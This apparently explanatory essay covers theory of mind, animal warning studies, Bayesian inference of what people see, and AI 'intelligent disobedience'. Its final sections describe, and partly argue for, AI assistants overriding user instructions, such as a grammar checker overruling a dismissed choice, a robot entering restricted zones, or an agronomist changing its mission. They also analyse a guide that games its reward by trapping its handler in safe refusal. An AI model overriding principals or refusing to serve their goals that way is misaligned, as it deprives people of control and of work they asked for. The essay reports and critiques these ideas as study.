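# Modeling What Other Agents Cannot Perceive, and Acting to Protect Them

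## What it means to know what someone else cannot see

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute perceptions, beliefs and goals to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Psychologists and biologists have argued over who has it since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee does. For safety, an especially important part of theory of mind is recognising that another agent has missed something and acting to prevent any resulting harm. An agent here is anything that perceives and acts, whether a person, an ape, a robot, a vehicle or an AI program. Every agent can miss things because its view is narrow or blocked, the light is poor, or its attention wanders. An agent that can work out another's limits may be able to protect it, and builders of driverless cars, robots and AI assistants would like their machines to do so.

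A pedestrian looking at a phone steps out from behind a parked van as a car approaches. Anyone watching from across the street can guess that the pedestrian does not know about the car. It is harder to tell why, and there are at least five possible reasons.

The car may be outside the pedestrian's field of view, the region an agent could see from its position and heading if nothing blocked it. A pedestrian looking down at a screen with their head turned slightly to the left can't see a car coming from the right, even on an empty street. Or the pedestrian may be facing the right way while the van occludes the car, meaning that it blocks the line of sight. An onlooker who knows the positions, the pedestrian's heading and the shape of the van can use geometry to identify both cases.

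One step further out, the van no longer blocks the pedestrian's view, but the pedestrian is reading a message and is unaware of the car. Even looking towards the car would not guarantee noticing it. An onlooker cannot tell from lines of sight alone whether the pedestrian has noticed the car, and needs signs of attention such as a glance or a change of pace.

The pedestrian may also look up and see the car but think it is slower or farther away than it is. Honking would then alert them to a car they have already seen, so braking is safer.

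Finally, suppose roadworks had closed the street when the pedestrian went into a shop, and the crew removed the barriers while the pedestrian was inside. The pedestrian comes out and crosses as if no traffic could come, because they missed the barriers being removed ten minutes earlier. The onlooker can't detect this by measuring where the pedestrian is looking now, and has to remember who was present when the crew removed the barriers.

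Accident statistics mostly don't separate these cases. In the British government's pedestrian factsheet, *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), the most common factor for pedestrians in fatal or serious collisions with vehicles is "ineffective observation", at 67% for 2020 to 2024 among collisions with at least one recorded factor. The figure for the vehicles involved is 50%. These are police officers' opinions, often formed quickly and without much investigation, and the statisticians converted them from an older set of categories. Even if the opinions are correct, "ineffective observation" could mean that the pedestrian never looked, looked at the side of a van, or looked at the car without noticing it.

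### Ignorance, false belief and two kinds of perspective

The pedestrian leaving the shop also differs from the one absorbed in a phone by having a false belief, that the street is still closed, rather than being ignorant, which means having no belief about the fact at all. The distinction is not always sharp, since someone who steps out without looking may vaguely assume that the road is clear, but it affects what the person will do next.

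Psychologists test whether children understand false belief with a short story. In a typical version, described by Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017) in *Mental files theory of mind*, Max puts his chocolate in one box and leaves, and someone moves it to another box. The child is asked where Max will say the chocolate is when he comes back. Many children begin to answer correctly at around four. If Max had never known where the chocolate was, he might open either box, or ask. Because he has a false belief, he goes confidently to the wrong one. Similarly, a pedestrian who is sure the street is closed has no reason to check for traffic before stepping off the kerb, unlike one who knows nothing about the traffic.

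Visual perspective taking has two levels. Level 1 is working out what another agent can see, and level 2 is working out how a thing looks from that agent's position. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a room, viewed from above, in which a person stands near a numeral on the floor. Whether the person can see the numeral is a level-1 problem, and whether it looks to them like a 6 or a 9 is a level-2 problem. Adults solve level-1 problems quickly by something like tracing a line of sight. Level-2 problems take them more effort, because they have to set aside their own view and rotate the scene mentally. Children manage level 1 earlier than level 2. Some tests require both levels, such as the Director Task, in which a speaker cannot see every object on a set of shelves.

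Level 1 is enough to tell that a van hides a car from a pedestrian, but it may take level 2 to tell that the pedestrian could misjudge an approaching car they can see. Seen from straight ahead, a car of width *w* at distance *d*, approaching at speed *v*, grows in angular width at a rate of roughly *wv*/*d*², which is sixteen times slower at 60 metres than at 15. An onlooker standing to the side sees the car move quickly past the shopfronts and may not appreciate how little it seems to move to the pedestrian at the kerb. Neither level covers inattention, or what someone missed by being elsewhere.

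### From perception to protection

Protecting someone from what they cannot perceive takes four steps. The protector must estimate what the other agent perceives, infer what it therefore does not know, predict what it will do as a result, and choose a protective action (warning, yielding, slowing, blocking or refusing). Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

An automated car might overlook the van's raised rear door, conclude that the pedestrian has a clear view, and reason correctly from that mistake to a dangerous decision. This is a failure to estimate perception, whether the car uses geometry or Bayesian inference from the pedestrian's movements. Another car might trace every sight line correctly but make a wrong inference about knowledge, assuming that a pedestrian who could see it knows it is there. A car might also correctly predict that the pedestrian will step into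 the road but then choose a bad response, such as sounding its horn at a person who is deaf.

Children can also know what someone does not know and still fail to predict what that person will do. In one experiment, children aged four to six learn that a rubber die is also an eraser. A puppet called Heinz, who does not learn this, watches as the die goes into one box and an ordinary eraser into another. Most children correctly say that Heinz does not know the die is an eraser. But when asked where he will go for an eraser, they choose the die's box as often as the other. Huemer and colleagues extended this experiment in a newer study of 129 children. Children who could handle simple false beliefs, but not beliefs about beliefs, made the mistake when Heinz saw the die after they had learned its second use. The mistake largely went away if he saw the die before they learned this, or if he only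 heard where it was. So, at least in children, correctly saying whether someone knows something is weak evidence of correctly predicting what they will do.

The opposite problem is that an agent can produce a good outcome without inferring anything about the other agent. A car that brakes for any object in its path protects oblivious and alert pedestrians equally without modelling either. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, give the example of holding a door for a colleague. One person does it after considering what the colleague wants and another does it from habit, and an observer cannot tell the difference. Habit may be enough for the situation, but it will probably fail once circumstances differ from those in which the agent acquired it, so it is worth testing whether an agent is using inference or habit. The test has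 to vary what the other agent knows while keeping the danger the same.

### The chimpanzee and the model snake

Crockford, Wittig and colleagues (2012), in *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger*, ran such a test in the wild by placing a model viper on the path a chimpanzee was about to take and recording the reactions of 33 individuals. They worked in Uganda's Budongo Forest with three models, two of gaboon vipers and one of a rhinoceros viper, according to the Max Planck Society's *I know something you don’t know* (2011). These snakes suit the test because they are very well camouflaged, can lie in one place for weeks, and are dangerous mainly to animals that have not seen them, so a chimpanzee that finds one is fairly safe while another walking behind it is still at risk.

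Chimpanzees that find a snake often give a quiet call, the alert hoo. The researchers compared calling in front of group members that had seen the snake, had only heard others call, or had done neither. The chimpanzees called significantly more often when they were with group members that had not seen the snake or had not been there for earlier calls. Vergano (2011), in *Chimps warn their unaware friends of dangers*, reports that they almost never called to companions that had also seen the model snake, and that they were about twice as likely to warn ignorant companions repeatedly as to warn those that had heard earlier alerts.

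The comparison works because a cry of fear should depend on the snake and the caller's own state, not on what a bystander knows. The team also directly tested three rival explanations: the caller's arousal, the risk it perceived, and the risk to the animals receiving the call. These affected how fast the chimpanzees called, but none significantly explained whether they called.

Schel, Townsend and colleagues (2013), however, pointed out in *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* that when the audience was wholly ignorant, the caller had usually just discovered the snake too, so more calls might simply have meant more shock. Looking only at callers that already knew about the snake avoids this problem. These chimpanzees did call more to companions that had heard calls without seeing the snake than to companions that had seen it, but that analysis rests on a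 small part of the data, and in all of it a chimpanzee was walking towards the snake. Chimpanzees are known to react fearfully to companions that move oddly, and walking up to a viper looks odd, so the caller could have been responding to the movement rather than to what its companion knew.

A second experiment, reported in *Vocalizing in chimpanzees is influenced by social-cognitive processes* (Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler, 2017), gave chimpanzees only a companion's call, with no other behaviour to read. A loudspeaker hidden near the path played a recorded call from a group member, either an alert hoo, which suggests that the caller has found a threat, or a similar-sounding "rest" hoo, which does not. Five to ten metres further on, the listening chimpanzee came upon the model snake. After a rest hoo, the ten chimpanzees tested gave more alert hoos and kept checking in the direction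 of the speaker. After an alert hoo, they soon lost interest in the speaker. Greater surprise at the snake after a rest hoo is unlikely to explain the difference, because the chimpanzees looked at the snake for about as long in both conditions and called more slowly after the rest hoo, when greater surprise should have made them call faster.

The same paper reanalysed the original trials and found behaviour closer to protection. In 14 of 37 trials, the chimpanzee moved to where it could see both the snake and its companions and looked back and forth between them, which the paper calls marking. In all 14, it stopped only after a companion had seen the snake. In the 22 trials with a call or marking, no companion passed within a metre of the snake, roughly biting distance. In 6 of the 15 trials without either signal, a companion did, apparently unaware of the snake. The chimpanzees decided when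 to signal, so the comparison is not randomised, but it is good evidence that the signals were useful.

Crockford and colleagues consider a simpler account still plausible. A chimpanzee may see any companion that has not yet reacted to the snake, by looking or calling, as being in danger, without attributing knowledge or ignorance to it. They also could not fully rule out learned associations between snakes and the behaviour of others. In *The motivation to inform others*, Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the role of past experience by showing nine wild males an unusually large spider, a danger new to them. The presence of uninformed companions significantly increased persistent gazing at the spider but not calling, which is modest support from a very small sample.

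In the forest, a rule such as "warn anyone who has not reacted to the snake" would protect companions about as well as actually understanding what they know. The two approaches would lead to different decisions when reactions don't match knowledge. For example, a companion that saw the snake yesterday might now walk calmly around it, or a pedestrian might look straight at a car without noticing it.

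### Bonobos and the partner behind the screen

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, worked in captivity rather than the forest to gain tighter control. Three male bonobos watched one experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A second experimenter, the partner, sat opposite behind a barrier with or without a window. After the barrier was removed, the partner behaved identically in both cases, waiting ten seconds, scanning the cups twice and wondering aloud where the food was. If he found it, the bonobo got it. The two cases differed only in whether he had been able to watch the food being hidden, with no predator to cause alarm and no telltale approach.

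The bonobos pointed more often, and sooner, when the partner had not seen. Each animal had 24 trials of each kind, and the odds of pointing were about 0.29 times as high when the partner knew as when he did not (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). Crockford, who led the chimpanzee work, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three animals showed the effect. The bonobos were working for their own food, so the result is evidence about informing, not protecting.

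Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, attributes the difference in the bonobos' pointing to their training. In this account, the bonobos had learned that pointing was unnecessary, because they had first completed many trials in which the partner watched the hiding and then handed over the food. Trials with a window resembled those training trials. With a solid barrier, a bonobo that did not point got its food only about a third of the time, which could have taught it to point. Townrow and Krupenye found no signs of learning over the test sessions, though that does not rule out habits formed before testing.

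Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, raise the more serious objection that an ape could point without thinking its partner is ignorant. A prisoner who sees a stranger pass the window will bang on the glass and point to the key without any view about what the stranger knows. Likewise, the bonobos may have expected the partner to find the food when he could see it being hidden, and had no expectation when he could not. "I know that he does not know" and "I do not know whether he knows" both lead to pointing. To separate them, Royka and Santos would test whether apes expect an ignorant person to look for information, or show surprise when one finds food on the first try among fifty hiding places. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, still prefer their own interpretation but agree that their experiment alone cannot rule out the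 other.

On Royka and Santos's account, the bonobos act like a car that sounds its horn whenever it cannot tell whether a pedestrian has noticed it. Such a car might prevent plenty of accidents, but it would also honk at many pedestrians who had seen it, and it could not predict what those who hadn't seen it would do.

The evidence on artificial agents comes from formal theory, tests of AI models, simulations, road recordings, driver studies, robot experiments, assistance for blind people and accident reports. Most of it addresses only one or two of the four steps, so evidence that an agent can estimate what a person sees does not show that it can protect that person.

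## Inferring what a person can see from what they do

People act on what they perceive, so an observer can infer some of what they perceive from what they do. Someone who walks straight towards a box lying on a path has probably not seen it, and each further step makes this more likely. Formal theory turns such guesses into calculations. It deals mainly with the first two steps of protecting someone, which are estimating what they perceive and inferring what they don't know. A short addition gives a rule for when to warn them.

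### The observation function and the update

The calculation starts from an observation function, a rule giving what an agent perceives in each state of the world. Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *In View or Out of View?*, write it as

*o* = φ(*s*, θ)

where *s* is the full state of the world, including where the person stands and which way they face, θ (theta) is the person's perceptual limit, and *o* is what they actually perceive. In their work, on a filter that steers a robot into or out of a person's sight, θ is the angle of a cone of vision. The function φ keeps whatever lies inside the cone and hides the rest. The person chooses actions using a goal and what they have observed so far, never *s* itself. Two people with the same goal in the same place will therefore sometimes behave differently if their limits differ, and this is what an observer can exploit.

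People miss things in plain view, and a vision cone alone doesn't account for this inattention. *Understanding and Imitating Human-Robot Motion with Restricted Visual Fields* (Bhatt, Zhen and colleagues, 2024) gives the cone a range as well as an angle, and adds a probability that the agent notices an object inside it.

The observer does not know θ, so it keeps a belief *b*, a probability for each possible value, and revises it after every action:

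*b*ₜ(θ) ∝ P(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, θ) × *b*ₜ₋₁(θ)

Here *a*ₜ is the latest action and *h*ₜ is the history the observer has watched up to then. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". After multiplying, the observer divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' theorem, applied after each action. The middle term is a model of human behaviour, which gives the probability that a person with limit θ would do what this person just did. The observer needs a way to obtain this model, and most of the problems discussed later in this section come from it.

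For the walker and the box, θ can be reduced to two possibilities, that the walker has seen the box or has not. Suppose the observer starts with a 0.2 probability that the walker has not seen it. A walker who hasn't seen the box takes the next step straight on with probability 0.9. One who has seen it does so with probability 0.3, and otherwise starts to turn aside. If the walker steps straight on, the observer multiplies 0.2 by 0.9 to get 0.18, and 0.8 by 0.3 to get 0.24. The probability that the walker hasn't seen the box is now 0.18 divided by the total of 0.42, or about 0.43. Each further step straight on triples the odds again, so the probability rises to 0.69 after two steps and 0.87 after three. If the walker had turned aside on the first step instead, the probability would have dropped to about 0.03.

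Bhatt and colleagues tested whether an observer can infer more complex limits than this. They simulated an agent that steers towards a goal and away from any obstacle it has detected, generated 500 journeys for each of several settings, and searched for the limits that made those journeys most likely. Their estimates of range and angle were within about 5% of the true values, and their estimates of the probability of noticing were within about 10%. Almost all the errors were overestimates, so the agents appeared to see slightly more than they did. For a protector, overestimating what an agent sees is worse than underestimating it, though errors this small would rarely matter.

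The larger reservation is that Bhatt and colleagues estimated each unknown assuming the others were known, including the exact rule by which the agent steered. Nobody has that rule for a real pedestrian. Eight volunteers played a version of the task, but the researchers set the players' cone of vision and used the recordings to learn how people steer. The results are good evidence that the mathematics works when the behavioural model is right. An observer of the box also has data from three steps rather than 500 journeys.

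### When a warning is worth the interruption

A probability of 0.43 does not by itself settle whether to call out. Let *p* be the probability that the walker is unaware of the box, *L* the loss if they trip, *e* the warning's effectiveness (the share of that loss it prevents), and *c* the cost of interrupting. If the observer stays silent, the expected loss is *pL*. If the observer warns, it is *p*(1 − *e*)*L* + *c*. Warning is better when

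*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(*eL*)

With an effectiveness of 0.8, a loss of 20 and a cost of 5, the threshold is 5/16, or about 0.31. The observer stays silent at first, when the probability is 0.2, and warns after the first step. If the loss were 200, as it might be with a car instead of a box, the threshold would be 0.03 and the observer should call out before the walker takes a step.

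The rule simplifies by treating every unaware walker as certain to trip. If only half of them would, the expected loss from being unaware is 10, the threshold doubles to 0.625, and the observer should hold back until the second step. The rule also compares warning now only with never warning, although the observer could wait and see. After the first step, a warning is worth 0.43 × 16 − 5, or about 1.9. Waiting for one more step is worth about 3.4 if a later warning would work just as well, because 44% of the time the walker turns aside and the observer avoids a pointless interruption. But late warnings usually work less well, and with these numbers waiting is better only if the warning's effectiveness stays above about 0.6. The observer should probably wait if there is a second to spare, but should not wait when somebody is stepping off a kerb.

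### The walker who means to step over the box

The figure of 0.3 is based on the assumption that people who have seen the box mostly want to go round it. Some will want to step over it, and until the last moment they walk just like people who haven't seen it. Fu and colleagues had the same problem in their work with robots. They found that estimating a person's view was closely tied to estimating the person's task, and that a method that considers only one may attribute an action to the wrong cause.

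The remedy is to infer the walker's awareness and goal together. Suppose the observer splits the 0.8 probability that the walker has seen the box into 0.2 for a walker who means to step over it and 0.6 for one who means to go round it. Walkers who mean to step over it go straight on with probability 0.9, the same as unaware ones, and those who mean to go round it do so with probability 0.1. Averaged over the two goals, a walker who has seen the box still goes straight on with probability 0.3 on the first step, so the only change is that the observer now keeps track of the goal.

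| Steps straight on | P(unaware), goal ignored | P(unaware), goal inferred too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The two columns diverge because the simpler calculation treats each step straight ahead as fresh evidence that the walker hasn't seen the box, even though a walker who has decided to step over it would also keep going straight. When the calculation includes goals, the steps rule out walkers who mean to go round, but being unaware of the box and meaning to step over it remain as likely as each other, as they were at the start. If the penalty for interrupting were 10 instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.625, so an observer who ignores goals would call out after the second step, while one who infers them would never call out.

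To get the probability that the walker is unaware of the box, the observer adds up the probabilities of every combination of goal and awareness in which the walker is unaware. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) applies the same calculation to a robot that is unsure of both a person's goal and what the person thinks the robot will do. Evidence helps the observer choose between explanations only if it is more likely under one than another. A glance down or a lengthened stride would suggest that the walker has seen the box. If the box were a metre tall, stepping over it would not be a plausible plan.

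### How people solve the joint problem

People seem to infer goals and beliefs together fairly easily when they watch someone act. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed volunteers animations of a hungry student looking for lunch on a campus. The campus has two parking spots for three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), and a building hides the farther spot from where the student starts. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he likes Mexican food best and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation.

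Their model reproduces this by multiplying the prior probability of the student's initial beliefs, desires and situation by three terms:

P(percept | situation) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(action | new belief, desires)

The first term is the observation function, which includes everything with a clear line of sight to the student, in all directions. The second is a Bayesian update, in which the student revises his beliefs about the trucks based on what he sees. The third assumes that he plans efficiently but not perfectly, and that each step takes a little effort. He chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value), so with a high β he nearly always takes the best action, and with a β of zero he acts at random. The model then infers from his path which combinations of beliefs and desires best explain it.

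In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 such scenarios and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed was in the far spot. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In the second experiment, 176 people, who knew the student's order of preference, saw 19 paths but not the food carts. They judged where the carts must be by inferring from his movements what he had seen. The model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.91.

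Baker and colleagues also tested versions of the model with parts removed. A version in which the student always knows where every truck is still correlated fairly well with the ratings of desires (0.72), but not with the ratings of beliefs (−0.02). So an onlooker who assumes that other people see everything may guess reasonably well what they want but not what they know. A version in which walking takes no effort did little better on beliefs, at 0.10.

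A rival model that did not represent mental states did surprisingly well. It linked movement towards a spot with belief that a truck was there, and it matched the full model on beliefs in the first experiment, at 0.77. It did worse on desires (0.62) and on the hidden carts (0.61), and the researchers had to fit its weights separately for each experiment. The overall results favour the full model, but the belief ratings alone would not show that people were reasoning about perception.

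The triangle has no real beliefs, so a good fit shows only that the model matches what viewers think about it, and viewers can agree with one another and still be wrong about real people. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others act rationally in settings where they don't. The experiments also involved only occlusion. The first displayed the region the student could see, so nobody had to work out that his view was narrow or that he was distracted.

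Later programs have kept the same parts. For example, the planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) has an explicit observation function and updates a character's belief about where an object is as the character looks into containers.

### What behaviour cannot settle, and what a wrong model does

Economists and computer scientists have long tried to infer what people want from what they choose. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this work in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The standard model describes a decision maker by their rewards, their beliefs about what each action will lead to, and how much weight they give the future. By Rawat and Rust's count, a small problem with ten states and three actions has 321 unknowns, while a complete record of how often the person takes each action in each state supplies only 20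 numbers. Many combinations of goals and beliefs will fit any such record perfectly.

Extra assumptions can make this inference possible. Researchers recovered what professional tennis players believe about their own serves by assuming that the players want to win the game. Watching the same person in different surroundings can also help. Rawat and Rust describe a proof that, if a person's beliefs are already known, observing them in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant. Comparing the walker's behaviour at a low box and at a tall one is an everyday version of this.

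The observer may also not know how skilled the person is. A clumsy walker may see the box, intend to go round it and still turn too late. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that nobody can infer a person's goals from behaviour without assumptions about how the person plans, and that watching them in many more tasks need not help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that real human data differ observably from data generated under the usual assumptions. Any practical observer therefore uses a model of people that is wrong to some degree.

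A wrong model can make the observer confident in a false conclusion. Bayesian updating divides probability only among the explanations the observer has considered, so if the true one is missing, the probability goes to whichever of the others best predicts the actions. An observer who has not considered that someone might step over the box will be more than 99% sure after six steps that a fully aware walker has not seen it. Smaller errors build up too. If people who have seen the box go straight on with probability 0.6, because most of them turn late, the probability that the walker has not seen it should be 0.46 after three steps, not 0.87.

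Those errors cause needless warnings, but others would cause the observer to miss someone in danger. Suppose a walker who is reading a phone and is unaware of the box drifts sideways for one step. The observer mistakes this for avoidance and lowers its probability that the walker is unaware to 0.03. The walker must then take three steps straight ahead before the probability rises back above the warning threshold of 0.31, and by then the walker may have reached the box.

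The observer can partly remedy this by estimating how well its model fits. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) treats β, the parameter for how reliably people choose the best action, as another unknown. In its example, a person heading for a known goal detours around a spill that is missing from the robot's model. The detour makes low values of β more probable, so the robot predicts a wider range of movements and allows for them in its plan.

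However, noticing the misfit takes time, and *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) found that a robot has more trouble noticing it when it starts out confident in its model. The delay can be dangerous. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) tested a robot in a roundabout with a distracted human whose behaviour did not fit the model. When the robot trusted the model completely, the collision rate was 25%. A version that tracked its confidence in the model detected the misfit early and took evasive action.

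This remedy works better for steering a robot around people than for deciding when to warn them. A robot that is unsure where someone will go can keep farther away. But in the example of the box, low confidence brings the 0.9 and the 0.3 closer together, so each step is weaker evidence and the probability stays near its starting value of 0.2. That is below the threshold, so the observer would give no warning because it did not understand the walker. A designer using such a rule needs to decide separately what the assistant should do when people behave in ways it cannot explain.

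### Beliefs about beliefs

So far the walker has ignored the observer. But a walker who sees someone beside the path may expect that person to call out if anything is in the way, and may take silence to mean that the path is clear. The observer therefore has to consider what the walker believes about the observer's knowledge and intentions.

The standard framework for such cases is the interactive partially observable Markov decision process. An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process describes a single agent that must act without seeing the whole state of the world, like the student looking for lunch. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) adds the other agent to the state. The observer is then uncertain about both the physical world and the other agent's observation function, beliefs and preferences.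 After each step, the observer must consider everything the other agent might have perceived, how likely each possibility was, and how the other agent would have updated its beliefs in response.

Their example is a game in which two players each face a pair of doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. A player can open a door or listen for growls, which correctly indicate the tiger's door 85% of the time. If either player opens a door, the game randomly places the tiger again, and earlier growls no longer help. So each player needs to estimate what the other has heard and whether the other is about to act. Door creaks help, but they are not fully reliable either.

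The beliefs nest in levels. A level-0 agent treats others as noise in the environment, a level-1 agent models a level-0 agent, and so on. Baker and colleagues' onlooker is at level 1, and the observer of a walker who relies on being warned would need to be at level 2 or higher.

The amount of computation this requires rises steeply with the number of levels. With *M* candidate models of the other agent at each of *l* levels, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that the observer has to solve on the order of *M*ˡ single-agent problems, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. No efficient general method is known for solving these problems over a fixed number of steps, and over an unlimited number no algorithm can solve every case. From the second level upwards, even writing the beliefs down is difficult. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) proves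 that a computable belief at that depth must assign zero probability to some of the other agent's possible beliefs.

Researchers therefore use approximations. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) plans by solving simpler problems in which the agent sees the whole state. This simplification keeps the calculation manageable but is awkward for modeling what agents cannot see.

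Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, track a person with nested beliefs but leave out the computationally heavy planning. In their experiment, people taught a card-sorting rule to a virtual learner. The learner estimated what the teacher thought it knew, compared that with what it actually knew, and spoke up when the estimated gap was large enough to justify speaking, much as the observer of the box does. For instance, it might report that the teacher seemed to want it to know the rule was about shape, but that colour was still possible.

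Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, who chose more informative cards when teaching this learner than when teaching two simpler ones, and rated its feedback as more useful. They did not finish significantly faster or feel more confident, and many found the learners equally easy to teach or could not tell them apart. Most people soon found a way to teach any of the three because the task was simple, so the study may understate how much second-order beliefs help when misunderstandings are more serious, such as when a pedestrian wrongly believes that a driver has seen them.

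## When a better-informed assistant should warn, refuse or defer

A person can ignore a warning, but the assistant's decision is harder when the person has given an order. Suppose a blind pedestrian tells a guide robot to go forward while the robot's sensors show a car running the red light. This is an information asymmetry, in which one agent knows something relevant that another does not. The robot can obey, describe the car and let the pedestrian decide, or refuse to move. Researchers use the term intelligent disobedience for refusing an instruction because it would harm the person giving it, who cannot perceive the danger.

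### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model this situation as a game between a leader (the handler), who proposes actions, and a follower (the guide), who obeys or disobeys each one. If the follower obeys, the pair carry out the action. If it disobeys, they stay where they are and the leader proposes another action or repeats the same one.

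The leader's actions fall into three classes. Goal actions lead straight to the leader's goal, harmful actions injure the leader, and "other" actions do neither. The follower can tell all three apart, but the leader recognises only goal actions and cannot distinguish harmful actions from other ones. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal, for a payoff of +1, or comes to harm, for a payoff of −1. The follower gets +1 for disobeying when the action is harmful and −1 for disobeying when it is not. In a version meant for training software by trial and error, the follower also loses 1 for obeying when the action is harmful.

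With only one step to play, the solution is simple. If a goal action is available, the leader proposes it, the follower obeys, and they get 1 and 0. If there is none, the follower should disobey harmful actions and obey the rest, and the leader gets 0 whatever they propose. (In one sentence Hornig and Mirsky have the follower disobey "other" actions too, but that would cost it 1 each time, and their formula has it obey them.)

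The follower's rule depends only on what the action would do, so the follower can play perfectly without working out what the leader sees. The game also covers ignorance but not false belief. A pedestrian who is sure the road is clear wrongly thinks that "forward" is a goal action, a mistake the leader in the game never makes.

### Safety traps

In a longer game, the pair can avoid harm forever and still never reach the goal. This happens in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of states in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another state in the set.

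Suppose a handler wants to get to a pharmacy and is standing with a guide robot in a hallway with two doors. One opens onto the street, where the pharmacy is one step away. The other opens onto a courtyard and locks behind them. The courtyard is a safety trap, where the handler can propose walking around, which is safe, or going straight on, which leads down an open stairwell.

Suppose also that the handler cannot tell the doors apart and chooses at random each time, in both the hallway and the courtyard. When the handler proposes the street door, the guide can obey, in which case they reach the pharmacy on the next step and the guide's total payoff is 0. The guide can instead refuse until the handler proposes the courtyard door, which lowers its payoff by 2 on average. In the courtyard, it gains 1 each time it blocks the stairwell, which happens on about half of the proposals. It recovers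 the lost 2 after about four proposals, and its total payoff then grows without limit, so a guide that maximises this payoff would keep the handler away from the pharmacy.

Hornig and Mirsky recognise this temptation and argue that the leader can overcome it. If the leader insists on actions that lead to the goal, a follower that keeps refusing collects only penalties, so it does better to obey. They conclude that optimal play reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable. The argument works on the street, where the handler recognises the goal action. In the hallway, it works only if the handler knows which door leads to the pharmacy, and the game's definition doesn't give them that knowledge.

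The obvious changes to the payoffs would not be enough. Hornig and Mirsky do not discount later payoffs, but even if each step counted 10% less than the one before, the courtyard would still be worth about 5 to a guide that had just entered it. Removing the bonus for blocking harm would end that gain, but the guide would then let the handler walk into the courtyard, because it loses 1 for refusing a harmless action. To make it insist on the street door, the designer would have to reward it for reaching the pharmacy, by more than 2 in this example. Without that reward, the guide has no reason to avoid the courtyard, although Hornig and Mirsky consider it an advantage that the follower needs no such reward, since its designer can concentrate on safety.

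Two other assumptions matter outside the game, and Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge both. The first is that the follower never errs. If it can err, a long stay in a safety trap is unsafe. A guide that misses one danger in a hundred has a 63% chance of obeying at least one of a hundred harmful commands.

The second assumption is that the world does not change. In the game, a dangerous crossing stays dangerous forever, but on a real street the car drives past. *R-HTN* (2026) describes planning agents that adapt a command when carrying it out would break one of their standing directives, while still trying to achieve what the user intended. It compares them to a guide dog that waits until it is safe to cross. Waiting would remove many traps. But the game treats staying put as harmless, which is a weakness. A guide that stops halfway across a road because the next step looks dangerous may have made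 things worse.

The follower also cannot speak. In the hallway, telling the handler that the other door leads to the street would solve the problem.

### The case for disobedient teammates

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues for assistants that can do more than block an action. Most cooperative AI systems follow instructions, so their teams benefit little when the system has better information than the people do. For example, she wants medical software to alert a physician who prescribes what looks like the wrong dose.

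She uses a five-step model from earlier work with Peter Stone. The agent keeps standing goals such as the handler's safety, interprets the current instruction, infers the plan behind it, checks whether the plan conflicts with the goals, and then mediates. It can mediate by proposing an alternative, asking a question or overriding the instruction. Inferring the plan requires theory of mind and lets the agent act early. For example, a guide robot might find that the next turn is safe but that the route ends at a crossing its handler cannot safely navigate, and suggest another route before they set off.

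Mirsky adapts the levels used for driverless cars into a scale of agency, and describes what disobedience would look like at each level.

| Level | Agent's autonomy | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
| 1 | Supports a person's actions | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user dismissed the suggestion |
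| 2 | Acts alone on well-defined subtasks | A robot vacuum refuses to continue when a small animal is in its path |
| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Acts alone within constraints | A warehouse robot enters a restricted zone in an emergency |
| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | A digital agronomist switches a farm to a crop outside its original mission |

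The scale measures how much authority an agent has, not how much more it knows than the person, and some of its examples are more persuasive than others. The vacuum and the surgical robot may have detected something the person missed, but the agronomist has only changed its mission. The grammar checker is an awkward example because Mirsky herself says that at level 1 the user decides whether to accept a correction. Information asymmetry is a good argument for the behaviour in the middle of the scale but a poor one for the behaviour at the top.

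### Objections to machines that refuse

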